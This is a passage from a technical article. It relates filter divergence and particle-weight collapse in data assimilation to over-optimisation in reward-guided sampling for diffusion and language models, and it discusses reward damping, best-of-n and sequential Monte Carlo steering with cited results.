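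Gottwald and Majda (2013) traced the failure in a ring of five variables in *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation*. They used six ensemble members and observed only one variable, very accurately (error variance R = 0.01, compared with the variable's natural variance of 33.7). In one run, the filter tracked the truth well until about time 55. During that period its members varied in effectively two directions, although the system itself moves in about four. The filter then underwent ordinary divergence, and for about four time units its estimate wandered through realistic states unrelated to the true one. After that, the error grew rapidly and was infinite by time 62.

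Sparse observations matter because the filter has to infer the unobserved variables from their correlations with the observed one. If variable 1 is observed and variable 2 is not, the correction to variable 2 is

P₂₁/(P₁₁ + R) × innovation,

where P₁₁ is the ensemble's variance for variable 1 and P₂₁ is its covariance between the two variables. A small ensemble tends to give a P₁₁ that is too small and covariances that are too large. Take P₁₁ = 0.04, P₂₁ = 0.4 and R = 0.01. An innovation of 1 then moves the unobserved variable by 8, and no instrument is there to contradict it. With R = 1, the same innovation would move it by only 0.38. Accurate observations are therefore the dangerous ones here. Gottwald and Majda saw the most blow-ups at R of about 0.025, and argue that above 2 the observations have too little influence to do this damage.

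Corrections of this size can put the estimate in a state that the real system never reaches. The model then pulls the estimate back very fast, which can make the numerical integration unstable. A computer advances a model in finite steps. If a variable decays at rate c, the simplest method with step length Δ multiplies it by 1 − cΔ at each step. With c = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the factor is 0.5, and the variable shrinks as it should. With c = 30, the factor is −2, so the variable doubles in size and changes sign at every step. In Lorenz-96 the rates depend on the variables themselves, so a step that is short enough for realistic states may be too long for impossible ones.

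The experiments support this account. Gottwald and Majda saw fewer blow-ups when they shortened the time step, and none when they used 400 ensemble members. In *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations*, Gottwald, Mitchell and Reich (2011) found none when they observed every variable or when they left enough time between observations for the ensemble to spread out again. *Low-rank statistical finite elements for scalable model-data synthesis* (2021) reports the same failure in a different kind of Kalman filter, which reached machine infinity after 23 steps. Replacing the integration method prevented the failure.

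Still, bad integration cannot be the whole explanation. In *Data assimilation for high dimensional nonlinear forecast problems* (2015), Kelly, Majda and Tong present a system that involves no integration. The state is a point in the plane, and the model rotates it, shrinks it towards the origin and rounds it to the nearest point of a grid. The true state stays at the origin. The filter has two members, and its update turns an error in the horizontal coordinate into a correction about twice as large in the vertical one. The rotation and rounding then return the members to their original arrangement, but farther out, and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that, for suitable parameters, the estimates grow exponentially with a probability as close to one as desired. The update alone can therefore make a filter's estimates grow without bound, even when the model pulls every state inwards. An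 unstable integrator makes this easier, and probably explains much of what happens in Lorenz-96.

### Adaptive inflation

In *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters*, Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015) show that an unmodified ensemble filter's estimates of the observed variables stay bounded if those variables, on their own, tend to lose energy (the sum of their squared values) when they have too much. When the observations cover the whole state, this keeps the whole estimate bounded. With partial observations the condition usually fails, and even where it holds, it doesn't guarantee that estimates of the unobserved variables stay bounded.

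Their remedy is a form of covariance inflation, which means deliberately enlarging the ensemble's variance. Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015), in *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation*, add an amount s to the forecast variance of every variable, but only when the filter seems to be malfunctioning. They monitor two quantities. Θ is the root-mean-square distance between the members' predicted observations and the actual ones, and Ξ is the size of the ensemble's covariance between observed and unobserved variables. If either exceeds its threshold, then

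s = c × Θ × (1 + Ξ),

with c a fixed positive constant, and otherwise s is zero. To set the thresholds, they ask how well a crude estimator would do if it knew only the system's long-run statistics and the latest observation. A filter that does worse than this has gone wrong.

The two-variable example shows why the addition helps. With s = 4, the correction to the unobserved variable becomes 0.4/(0.04 + 4 + 0.01) = 0.10 instead of 8, while the observed variable moves almost all the way to its reading. Multiplying the whole covariance matrix by a large factor instead raises the correction towards 0.4/0.04 = 10, because it enlarges P₂₁ along with P₁₁. This fits Gottwald and Majda's observation that moderate multiplicative inflation made blow-ups rarer, but too much made them far more common.

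Tong and colleagues prove that if the model tends to lose energy when it has too much, the adaptive filter does too. The average squared size of its estimates then stays bounded for all time, whichever variables are observed and whatever positive thresholds the user picks. If the system also has random noise in every direction, the effect of errors in the starting ensemble decays exponentially. Neither result limits how far the estimates can be from the truth.

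The experiments again used five variables, one of them observed with variance 0.01, and six ensemble members. Each filter ran 100 times at three strengths of turbulence, set by F. Constant inflation always added 0.1 to the variances. The crude estimator's root-mean-square error was 7.02 at F = 8 and 12.93 at F = 16.

| Filter | Blow-ups, F = 4 | Blow-ups, F = 8 | Blow-ups, F = 16 | Error, F = 8 | Error, F = 16 |
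|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 12 | 100 | not reported | not reported |
| Constant inflation | 0 | 0 | 18 | 3.61 | not reported |
| Adaptive inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.60 | 24.48 |
| Constant and adaptive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.57 | 11.91 |

Adaptive inflation prevented every blow-up, but on its own it was less accurate than the crude estimator at both F = 8 and F = 16, so it only turned catastrophic divergence into ordinary divergence. Combining it with constant inflation worked better, and at F = 16 reducing the constant part to 0.02 lowered the error to 8.51. Constant inflation alone at that setting blew up in 42 of 100 runs. A little constant inflation keeps the filter accurate, and adaptive inflation keeps it from blowing up when it fails.

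More careful integration also kept the estimates finite without making them accurate. With a stable "implicit" method, the plain filter never blew up at F = 16, but its error was 20.38 and each run took about 660 seconds instead of 2.4. This failure is harder to notice than a blow-up because the estimates still look like weather when they no longer track the true state.

### A variance that is too small

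The lake filter and the five-variable filter fail in opposite ways. On the lake, P is too small and the filter ignores good readings. In the five-variable ring, a small R and a badly estimated covariance let one reading drastically change variables it is barely related to. Gottwald and Majda pass on a colleague's report of blow-ups in real weather prediction models, and link them to observation error variances set too small. Particle filters have a similar problem. According to the tutorial *Particle Filters*, if the assumed measurement noise is much lower than the real noise, ordinary readings make the correct particles look very unlikely, and resampling removes them.

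In all these cases, the calculation uses a low error variance the same way whether it came from years of measurements or from a guess, because the gain formula has no term for where P and R came from. Steering has the same weakness, with a large reward strength λ in place of a small R. At λ = 5 in the previous section's table, even with an unbiased reward, the gap between the variance of the steered samples and their actual squared error was similar to the lake filter's at the tenth cycle.

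## Can guidance over-optimise a reward that is correct?

A sampler can over-optimise even a correct reward, because practical guidance does not draw from the tilted distribution. Reward hacking often appears when someone increases the reward strength λ, and the scores rise while the samples get worse. People usually blame the reward, but the sampler may be the cause. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) show this over-optimisation in *Are we really tilting?* for a Gaussian base model with a quadratic reward. The thermometer example has the same form, so the size of the error is easy to calculate.

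### Exact guidance and the usual shortcut

Let z be the current noisy state and x the finished sample. At each denoising step, exact guidance pushes z in the direction of

the gradient, with respect to z, of log E[exp(λr(x)) | z].

The average E is over all the finished samples the base model might still produce from z, and its logarithm is λ times the soft value described in the first section. If the sampler adds noise on a "memoryless" schedule, which makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise, following this push to the end gives the tilted distribution.

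The average is infeasible to compute exactly for a large model. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards. The usual shortcut is to draw k predicted finished samples from z, average exp(λr) over them, and take the gradient of the average's logarithm. Each prediction takes a lot of compute, so k is small, often one. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the push is λ times the gradient of one sample's reward.

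A single prediction is noisy, but Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the random errors average out as the sampler takes smaller steps. A systematic error remains, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

It takes even less compute to score the denoiser's estimate of the clean output, which is the mean of the possible finished samples. For a Gaussian base model and a quadratic reward, the resulting push equals the average one-sample push, so the results below apply to this method too.

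### How far one predicted sample overshoots

Let the base model have mean μ and variance σ², and let the reward be −(x − a)². The tilted distribution moves the mean a fraction 2λσ²/(1 + 2λσ²) of the way from μ to a, and divides the variance by 1 + 2λσ². This fraction is the Kalman gain with R = 1/(2λ). Dandapanthula and Boffi derive what one-sample guidance does instead. It multiplies the variance by exp(−2λσ²), and it moves the mean by the fraction

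√(πλσ²) × exp(−λσ²) × erfi(√(λσ²)),

where erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard function available in numerical software. The table evaluates both sets of formulas, with variances as fractions of σ².

| λσ² | Exact shift of the mean | One-sample shift | Exact variance | One-sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
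| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

Weak guidance is nearly correct. When λσ² exceeds about 0.85, the mean moves past the reward's peak, which no correct update could do. At higher strengths, the samples become almost identical.

In the thermometer example, λσ² is 2 and the correct distribution has a mean of 20.6 °C and a variance of 0.8. One-sample guidance gives a mean of 21.56 °C and a variance of 0.07, so almost all of its samples are above both the forecast of 19 °C and the reading of 21 °C.

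Over many such days, with a thermometer whose error variance really is 1, this would look like reward hacking. Correctly drawn samples have a mean squared distance of 1 from the reading, just as the true temperature does. One-sample guidance reduces this distance to 0.47, which raises the average reward. But the samples become less accurate, even though the reward is correct. Their mean squared distance from the true temperature rises from 1.6 to 2.0, which is still much better than the 8 without steering.

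### The missing variance

Suppose that, given z, the finished sample is Gaussian with mean x̂ and variance s². Averaging exp(−λ(x − a)²) over this distribution gives a constant times

exp(−λ(x̂ − a)²/(1 + 2λs²)).

Exact guidance follows the gradient of this exponent. The shortcut follows the gradient of −λ(x̂ − a)², without the denominator. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore propose "reward damping", which keeps the cheap one-sample push but replaces λ at each step with

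λ/(1 + 2λs²).

Early in sampling, when z is mostly noise, s² is close to σ² and the guidance is weak. As sampling removes the noise, s² shrinks to zero and the guidance strength rises to λ. For a Gaussian base model with the same variance in every direction, the paper proves that this schedule recovers the exact guidance.

The damped strength equals 1/(2(R + s²)), so reward damping is the same as replacing R by R + s². This equivalence comes from the calculation here, not from Dandapanthula and Boffi.

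It also shows where the overshoot comes from. The mismatch a − x̂ is an innovation, and its variance is R + s², because both the reading and the prediction are uncertain. A correct step updates the predicted finished sample by

s²/(R + s²) × (a − x̂).

The shortcut uses a gain of s²/R, which leaves the prediction's variance, s², out of the denominator, so the gain can exceed one. At the start of sampling in the thermometer example, s² is 4. The correct gain is 0.8, which gives an updated prediction of 20.6 °C, but the shortcut's gain is 4, which gives 27 °C. The sampler takes only a small step towards that value, and the error shrinks as s² falls, so the samples end near 21.6 °C rather than 27 °C.

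Lowering a constant λ cannot replace damping, because no single value corrects both the mean and the variance. At λσ² = 1, lowering λ until the variance is right still leaves a shift in the mean of 0.77 instead of 0.67. Samplers that do not use the memoryless schedule have an opposite error, which makes the shift too small and the variance too large. This error partly offsets the overshoot, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no practical schedule makes the two cancel exactly.

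People who use diffusion models for data assimilation already add a variance of this kind. *Score-based Data Assimilation* (2023) adds a term to the observation variance to account for the uncertainty of the denoised estimate. The idea comes from the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear models. Without such a term, the guidance was very unstable at high noise levels. *Generative Data Assimilation of Sparse Weather Station Observations at Kilometer Scales* (2024) uses the same correction to combine weather station readings with a diffusion model of the atmosphere.

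Weather researchers have also run into the uncorrected problem. The ensemble score filter, a diffusion-based alternative to the ensemble Kalman filter, evaluates the likelihood's gradient at the noisy state and multiplies it by a factor chosen for convenience. *IEnSF* (Zhang, Bao and Zhang, 2025) points out that a larger ensemble does not remove the resulting bias. In one test, the forecast was centred on the origin of a plane, and an instrument measured a distance of 2 from the point (6, 6), which is about 8.5 from the origin. The filter gave the likelihood too much weight and pulled the samples too close to the observation. A particle filter did worse and kept only one particle. The paper's own version samples repeatedly, using each pass to improve its estimate of where the finished samples lie, and its results moved towards the correct distribution.

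### Do more predicted samples fix it?

With several predicted samples, those closest to a get the most weight, which reduces the weighted average distance to a and weakens the push. With infinitely many samples, that distance shrinks by exactly the missing factor R/(R + s²). A single sample gets all the weight whatever its reward, so there is no such correction.

But the correction grows slowly with k. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the results of k-sample and one-sample guidance differ by at most a constant times √(log k). They measure the difference by pairing the samples of the two distributions as closely as possible and taking the largest distance within any pair. The bound grows at this rate because a weighted average cannot go beyond the most extreme of its k members, and the largest of k Gaussian draws grows only about as fast as √(log k). Doubling the maximum correction possible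 with 8 samples therefore requires 8⁴ = 4,096 samples. The constant depends on λ and the base model's variance, but not on the number of dimensions. The bound limits how much extra samples can help, but it can't be used to determine how many a particular problem needs.

Geyfman and colleagues study shortcuts whose errors more computation cannot fix. They prove that scoring the denoiser's mean generally gives the wrong likelihood. If the predicted mean lies on the reward's peak, this shortcut returns the highest possible likelihood. The true likelihood is an average over all the possible finished samples, and it is lower because some of them lie off the peak. In the thermometer example with s² = 4, it is 45% of the maximum. A second common shortcut replaces the distribution of possible finished samples with a Gaussian around the denoiser's mean. This fails when there are two separate groups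 of outcomes, like the two storm tracks in the previous section, because the Gaussian is centred in the gap between them. Drawing more samples from this Gaussian reduces the sampling noise but does not remove the error.

They propose two estimators that do converge to exact guidance. Both use samples from the base model's actual distribution of finished outputs. The first is the k-sample gradient that Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse. The second, which needs no gradient of the reward, weights each predicted sample by its likelihood and moves the noisy state towards the weighted average. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, use the same two estimators and train a network to draw each predicted sample in one step.

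With one sample, the gradient-based estimator overshoots, as described above, while the gradient-free estimator does not steer at all, because the weight cancels and leaves only the base model's prediction. The formulas therefore suggest that the gradient-free estimator is safer when samples are few, although it may barely follow the reward.

Geyfman and colleagues tested guidance on five inference problems with known correct distributions. They trained a classifier to tell each method's samples from correct ones. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing and 1 means it was always right, so lower is better. With each method at its best settings, the new gradient-free estimator averaged 0.527 across the problems and the new gradient-based one 0.681. Scoring the denoiser's mean gave 0.803 and the Gaussian shortcut 0.750. Both new estimators improved with more computation,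 while the older guidance methods generally did not.

They also reconstructed 100 black hole images from simulated radio-telescope data and measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. The best earlier guidance method reached 26.1 dB in 45 seconds. The gradient-free estimator reached 25.4 dB in 48 seconds with 128 predicted samples per step. With 65,536 samples it reached 27.1 dB, but each image took about six hours. This measure compares a reconstruction with one reference image, so these results are weaker evidence of correct uncertainty than those from the five inference problems. Geyfman and colleagues also concede that their method fails when only a very thin set of outputs satisfies the reward, because no predicted sample is likely to land in that set.

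Potaptchik and colleagues report that their sampler beat best-of-1000 on several image rewards with only one predicted sample per step, a large saving in computation. But one-sample guidance also raises the reward by overshooting, so we can't tell from a high reward whether the samples follow the tilted distribution.

### Why multiplying the gradient is not tempering

Users of diffusion models commonly adjust a reward's influence by multiplying its guidance by a "guidance scale" γ. Geyfman and colleagues prove that this does not raise the likelihood to the power γ (which would be tempering for γ below one), even if the original gradient is exact. To do that, the likelihood of each finished sample would have to be raised to the power γ before averaging. Scaling the guidance raises the average to that power instead, which gives a different result unless the likelihood is constant.

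The Gaussian case shows the size of the error. Raising the likelihood to the power γ changes R to R/γ, so the denominator of the gain should be R/γ + s². Multiplying the gradient gives (R + s²)/γ, which also divides the prediction's own uncertainty by γ. Carrying this through to the end of sampling, with the memoryless schedule, gives a variance of

σ²/(1 + 2λσ²)^γ instead of σ²/(1 + 2γλσ²).

We derived this formula using Dandapanthula and Boffi's equations. In the thermometer example with γ = 2, the correct mean is 20.8 °C and the correct variance is 0.44. Doubling the exact gradient gives a mean of 21.1 °C, which again overshoots the reading, and a variance of 0.16. With γ = 1/2 the error reverses, and the variance is 1.79 instead of 1.33. The guidance scale therefore changes the reward's strength more than intended, increasing it too much when the scale is above one and reducing it too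 much when the scale is below one.

### Choosing between modes

A base model may produce several distinct kinds of output, called modes. Exact guidance can draw a sample towards a distant mode if the reward there is high, because it averages over every possible finished sample. The shortcut's predictions usually lie in the same mode as the current state, so they provide almost no information about the other modes.

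Dandapanthula and Boffi give an extreme example in which a base model produces positive and negative numbers equally often, in two well-separated groups, and the reward subtracts a penalty c from every negative number. The tilted distribution puts probability 1/(1 + exp(−λc)) on the positive group. But the reward is flat on either side of zero, so its gradient there is zero, and guidance with any finite number of predicted samples leaves that probability at one half.

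Applying best-of-n to the guided sampler fixes this when the reward is correct. It fails only if all n runs end in the negative group, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In an experiment with λc = 5, guidance alone succeeded 50.2% of the time, best-of-2 74.0% and best-of-8 99.6%. The tilted distribution puts 99.3% of its probability in the positive group, so n = 8 is about right. With λc = 1 it would put only 73% there, and best-of-8 would favour the positive group far too strongly, so the number of runs has to suit the reward strength.

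A checkerboard experiment shows the same failure with a smooth reward. The base model drew points evenly from 18 squares, and the reward was highest near one location. The correct distribution had a total variance of 0.46, but one-sample guidance gave 1.93 and eight-sample guidance gave 1.40 because too many points stayed in distant squares. The shortcut can make samples too similar within a mode and too spread out across modes.

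### Results on an image generator

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When they rewarded blueness in a picture of an artist by candlelight, ordinary guidance produced a flat blue image without the artist or the candles. Damped guidance produced a very blue picture that kept both. When they rewarded brightness in one corner of a scene with a welder, ordinary guidance removed the welder, but damped guidance did not. With ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, ordinary guidance left out an archaeologist's brush and a requested split scene, and damping restored both. Damping worked at least as well as using eight predicted samples, with about an eighth of the computation per guided step.

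These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that the missing variance caused the bad pictures. The comparisons rest on four images per setting. Nobody knows σ for such a model, so the experiments used tuned values from 0.05 to 0.15. Every gradient was also rescaled to the same length for numerical stability, so λ no longer has its exact meaning. Blueness is a poor measure of what anyone wants from a picture. The true tilted distribution might also lose the artist if λ were high enough, but nobody can sample from it to check.

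Another test measured the reward directly. The prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model's answer when asked whether "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives the average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
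| One-sample guidance | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Eight-sample guidance | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

One-sample guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise, so the optimisation itself failed, rather than producing bad images with high scores. Damping helped, but picking the best of four unguided images helped more. With the best of 16 images, the differences between methods are smaller than the uncertainty.

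### Two opposite kinds of overconfidence

Over-guided sampling and filter divergence both come from leaving out a variance, but they have opposite effects on the gain. The lake filter in the previous section omits the model's error from P, so its gain is too small and it gives too much weight to the forecast. The guided sampler omits s² only from the denominator, so its gain is too large and it gives too much weight to the reward. In the thermometer example, the gain starts at 4 when it should start at 0.8. Both methods end with a spread far smaller than the actual error.

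Enlarging the forecast variance cures filter divergence by raising the gain. A sampler that already follows the reward too closely needs a lower gain instead, which reward damping provides by increasing R.

However, damping only makes the sampler match the chosen λ. If the reward's real error variance is larger than 1/(2λ), even exact guidance gives the reward too much weight. Adding s² cannot correct this, because s² measures uncertainty about the finished sample, not about the reward.

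## Do more particles help when the reward is wrong?

Reward damping corrects gradient guidance. Resampling and best-of-n need no gradient, and drawing more samples does not correct a wrong reward in either method. With enough particles, a correctly built resampling method samples from the tilted distribution as accurately as desired. If the reward is wrong, the extra particles remove only the sampling error, so the samples follow the wrong distribution more closely. With best-of-n, a larger n also makes the steering stronger.

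### Weight collapse with a correct likelihood

A particle filter can fail even when its likelihood is perfect, because one particle can receive most of the weight. In the thermometer example, the three forecasts received weights of 0.0003, 0.12 and 0.88. The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals N when N particles have equal weights, and one when a single particle has all the weight. For the three forecasts it is 1.3.

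Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated larger problems with d independent variables, each with a forecast variance of 1 and one reading with an error variance of 1. As d rose from 10 to 50 to 100, they raised the number of particles from 316 to 17,676 to 100,000, but the largest weight still moved towards one. They proved that this happens unless the number of particles grows at least exponentially in the cube root of d. Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, showed that in Gaussian problems the exponent must grow almost in proportion to d. Assuming heavier-tailed observation errors, as an oceanographer had proposed, only slowed the collapse.

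The collapse occurs because a log-likelihood adds up one term per reading. When the number of readings, d, is large, the particles' log-weights are roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ that grows as √d. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, compare the two largest weights. The ratio of these weights is exp(σ × gap), where the gap between the two largest of N standard Gaussian draws is about 1/√(2 log N). For 1,000 particles the gap is about 0.27, so the ratio is about 2 when σ is 3 and about 3,200 when σ is 30. Halving the gap would take a trillion (1,000⁴) particles.

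For Gaussian log-weights with variance v, the mean of the squared weights is exp(v) times the square of the mean weight. The effective sample size is therefore about

N × exp(−v).

In steering, an output's log-weight is λ times its reward, so the variance of the log-weights is v = λ²Var(r), and doubling λ multiplies v by four. The tilted distribution's average reward is √v standard deviations above the base model's average. The table starts from a λ that gives v = 9.

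| Reward strength | Variance of log-weights | Particles per effective sample | Target's average reward, in standard deviations above the base average | Base outputs above that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ/2 | 2.25 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |
| λ | 9 | 8,100 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 2λ | 36 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 6 | 1 in a billion |

With 1,000 particles and a variance of 9, the formula gives an effective sample size of 0.12, which means the sample has collapsed. The effective sample size computed from the weights themselves can never fall below one, and it may be misleadingly high because the sample often lacks the outputs that should carry most of the weight.

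Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder (2015), in *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us*, restate a 2008 result by Snyder and colleagues that the number of particles must grow exponentially with the variance of the log-weights. The raw number of variables does not determine this variance. If a is the forecast variance divided by the observation error variance, their formula implies that each independent reading adds a + 3a²/2 to the log-weight variance on average. A thousand weak readings with a = 0.01 therefore add about as much variance as four stronger ones with a = 1, and a variable that no instrument observes adds none. Bickel and colleagues define the effective dimension as the sum of a over all readings. If this sum stays finite as readings accumulate, the weights don't collapse, however many dimensions there are.

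In weather forecasting, the effective dimension is very large. A million independent readings with a = 0.1 would give a variance of 115,000, and exp(115,000) has about 50,000 digits. In steering, the reward is a single number, so an image's millions of pixels matter only through λ²Var(r).

Bickel and colleagues point out that tempering the likelihood with a fixed power does not solve the weather problem either. A power of one half divides the variance of the log-likelihood by four, but that variance still grows with the number of readings.

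### Resampling in stages

Weighting only the finished outputs is an inefficient way to reach a strongly tilted distribution. If a sampler could split the variance of 9 into nine independent stages of variance 1 and resample after each, about 37 of 100 particles would count at each stage. If the sampler weighted the particles only once, at the end, the formula would give 0.01.

Sequential Monte Carlo, often called Feynman–Kac steering when applied to diffusion models, relies on this advantage. *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering* (Hartman, Wallin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the protein generator RFdiffusion. At chosen denoising steps, the denoiser predicts each particle's finished backbone. One program then proposes an amino acid sequence for that backbone, and another relaxes the structure and computes a score, such as the predicted binding energy.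 The sampler resamples the particles by this score and continues denoising.

A particle's weights across all steps must multiply to exp(λ × final reward). Suppose its predicted reward goes from 0 to 1, then 3, then 4, with λ = 1. Weighting each step by the change in reward gives e¹ × e² × e¹ = e⁴, which is correct. Weighting each step by the current reward gives e¹ × e³ × e⁴ = e⁸, as if λ were 2. A final correction could undo this double counting, which the first section describes, but Hartman and colleagues treat this "immediate" weighting, and two others that use the maximum or the sum of the rewards, as heuristics.

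In the paper's tests, the heuristic versions gave high final rewards but quickly made the sequences alike, while weighting by the change in reward balanced reward and diversity more steadily. A larger λ also raised the reward and reduced diversity. The paper is inconsistent about the number of particles: more particles increased diversity according to the text, but reduced it according to a figure caption. Steering towards a better predicted binding energy raised the share of designs that passed a separate folding check by 89.5%.

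Minot, Friedensohn and Weber (2026) give fuller numbers in *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design*. They designed the binding loops of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, on a fixed framework called a scaffold. They steered with the confidence score of one structure predictor, ESMFold2, and judged the finished designs with another, AlphaFold2-Multimer. The table shows their results for steering with resampling on a fixed schedule.

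| Target protein | Pass rate, unsteered | Pass rate, steered | Passing designs per GPU-hour, unsteered | Passing designs per GPU-hour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 | 14.9% | 42.7% | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| IL-7Rα | 22.9% | 62.2% | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| BHRF1 | 9.7% | 20.2% | 4.8 | 7.0 |

The pass rate at least doubled on every target, but the gain per GPU-hour was smaller because scoring unfinished designs takes time. An adaptive version, which resampled only when the effective sample size fell to half the number of particles, did slightly worse in these tests. Designs from the same run had similar shapes in the main binding loop, but the shapes differed between runs, so several smaller runs may be better than one large run when variety matters.

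Lost variety is harder to restore in language models than in diffusion models, because later steps cannot revise the text already written. Fearnhead and Künsch describe filters that store each particle's whole history. Every resampling drops some histories, and with N particles, all of them share the same distant past after on the order of N log N steps. For 32 partly written texts, N log N is about 110. If a sampler resampled at every token, texts several hundred tokens long would usually share one opening.

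### Errors in the intermediate scores

Resampling in stages works only if the intermediate scores predict the final one. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) works out how accurate the intermediate scores must be for a language model that writes in T steps, such as sentences. The ideal score of a partial text, exp(λ × soft value), is an average over all possible endings, so it must equal the average ideal score one step later. The largest factor by which an approximate score breaks this rule is 1 + ε, where ε is the Bellman error. For example, if a partial text scores 1.0 and its continuations average 1.1, ε is at least 0.1.

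Suppose also that the score never changes by more than a factor L in one step. Zhu and Lu prove that the sampler's output probabilities are within δ of the correct ones if the number of particles is at least

L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ).

With 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the power of 1 + ε is about 370. With ε = 0.1, it is about 4 × 10²⁴. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, this factor stays bounded and the number of particles grows only in proportion to T. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method's running time must grow at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), so a fixed error per step makes sufficiently long texts infeasible.

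The particle bound gives a number of particles that guarantees success, but fewer may be enough. For L = 2, ε = 0.01, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 12 million particles, far more than anyone would run. Zhu and Lu also analyse a sampler that builds one text at a time and accepts or rejects each by comparing it with the last accepted text. Its running time grows with log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ, so reaching high accuracy takes much less time.

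These results all take the final reward as given. They bound the distance to the tilted distribution, which may be far from what anyone wants.

### Localisation

Ensemble Kalman filters work with 50 to a few hundred members in weather models with hundreds of millions of variables, where a particle filter would collapse. Morzfeld and colleagues explain why by treating the Kalman filter's members as particles and giving them weights. If the filter overstates the variance of each of 500 variables by 14%, a typical sampling error for 50 members, their formula gives an effective sample size of about one. Yet the estimate at each location is almost as good as it could be. The global weights collapse because they combine the small errors from every location, but forecasters only need each location to be about right.

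Localisation uses this by letting each observation affect only its neighbourhood. In an ensemble Kalman filter, the weather centre multiplies the estimated covariance between two places by a factor that falls from one to zero with distance. This removes chance correlations, for example between the wind over Paris and the temperature in Sydney. In a particle filter, the centre can compute separate weights for each region from nearby readings, which divides the variance among regions much as resampling in stages divides it among steps. If nine independent regions each contribute a variance of 1, then 100 particles give an effective sample size of about 37 in each region, even though the global weights have collapsed.

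Localisation introduces some bias and, in particle filters, creates breaks between regions. If one region keeps its weather from particle 12 and the next from particle 80, the winds may not match at the border. Fearnhead and Künsch warn that such breaks can have drastic consequences when the model next runs, because many models depend on differences between neighbouring points. They cite a theoretical result by Rebeschini and van Handel in which the errors don't grow with dimension but are small only away from the borders.

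These conditions suggest that localisation would work for steering only if the reward were a sum of scores for separate parts, distant parts were nearly independent under the base model, and the sampler could repair the joins between parts. Sharpening a blurred photograph comes fairly close, because each blurred pixel depends only on nearby sharp ones and the remaining denoising steps could smooth the joins. An essay is a poor fit because its conclusion has to match its opening and a reader judges the whole. A program with separate tests for each function is somewhere in between. These are inferences from the weather literature and need testing. Even where localisation worked, it would only reduce the number of particles needed to follow the reward, and wouldn't correct errors in the reward itself.

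### How much of a higher score is real?

Suppose an output's proxy reward is its true value plus independent noise, and both follow Gaussian distributions across the base model's outputs. Write P for the variance of the true value and R for the variance of the noise. The covariance between the score and the true value is P, and the variance of the score is P + R. For an output that scores s above average, the expected true value is therefore above average by

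P/(P + R) × s.

The fraction P/(P + R) is the Kalman gain. When any method that selects outputs by their scores alone raises the average score, the average true value rises by P/(P + R) times as much, or half as much if the two variances are equal.

The next table applies this to best-of-n with P = R = 1. The last column shows the result of selecting by the true value instead.

| n | Gain in score | Gain in true value | Gain with a perfect reward |
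|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winner's score exceeds its true value by 1.09 at n = 10 and by 2.72 at n = 10,000. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's worth. The true value still rises with n, so Gaussian noise that is independent of the true value makes extra samples less useful but never harmful. The same holds for the tilted distribution, where the score rises by λ(P + R) and the true value by λP.

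More particles don't average this noise away, because a trained reward model's noise is fixed. But some rewards involve a random step, and averaging over repeats of that step does help. Hartman and colleagues' reward depends on a randomly chosen amino-acid sequence. When they averaged the reward over several such sequences, the final reward rose and diversity hardly changed. The formula shows when to score outputs repeatedly rather than draw more of them. With P = R = 1 and fresh noise at each scoring, scoring 400 outputs once each raises the true value by 2.10, while scoring 100 outputs four times each raises it by 2.24. With only 40 scorings available, scoring 40 outputs once each is better than scoring ten outputs four times each.

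Errors that many outputs share are more dangerous. In a second experiment, Minot and colleagues let particles on six scaffolds compete for the same computing budget. The sampler gave 53% of its particles to a scaffold with high ESMFold2 scores, but none of its designs passed the AlphaFold2-Multimer check. More particles would not have exposed the error, because the steering score overrated designs on that scaffold in the same way. The method still produced 10.8 passing designs per GPU-hour, compared with 2.2 without steering, because designs on other scaffolds did well.

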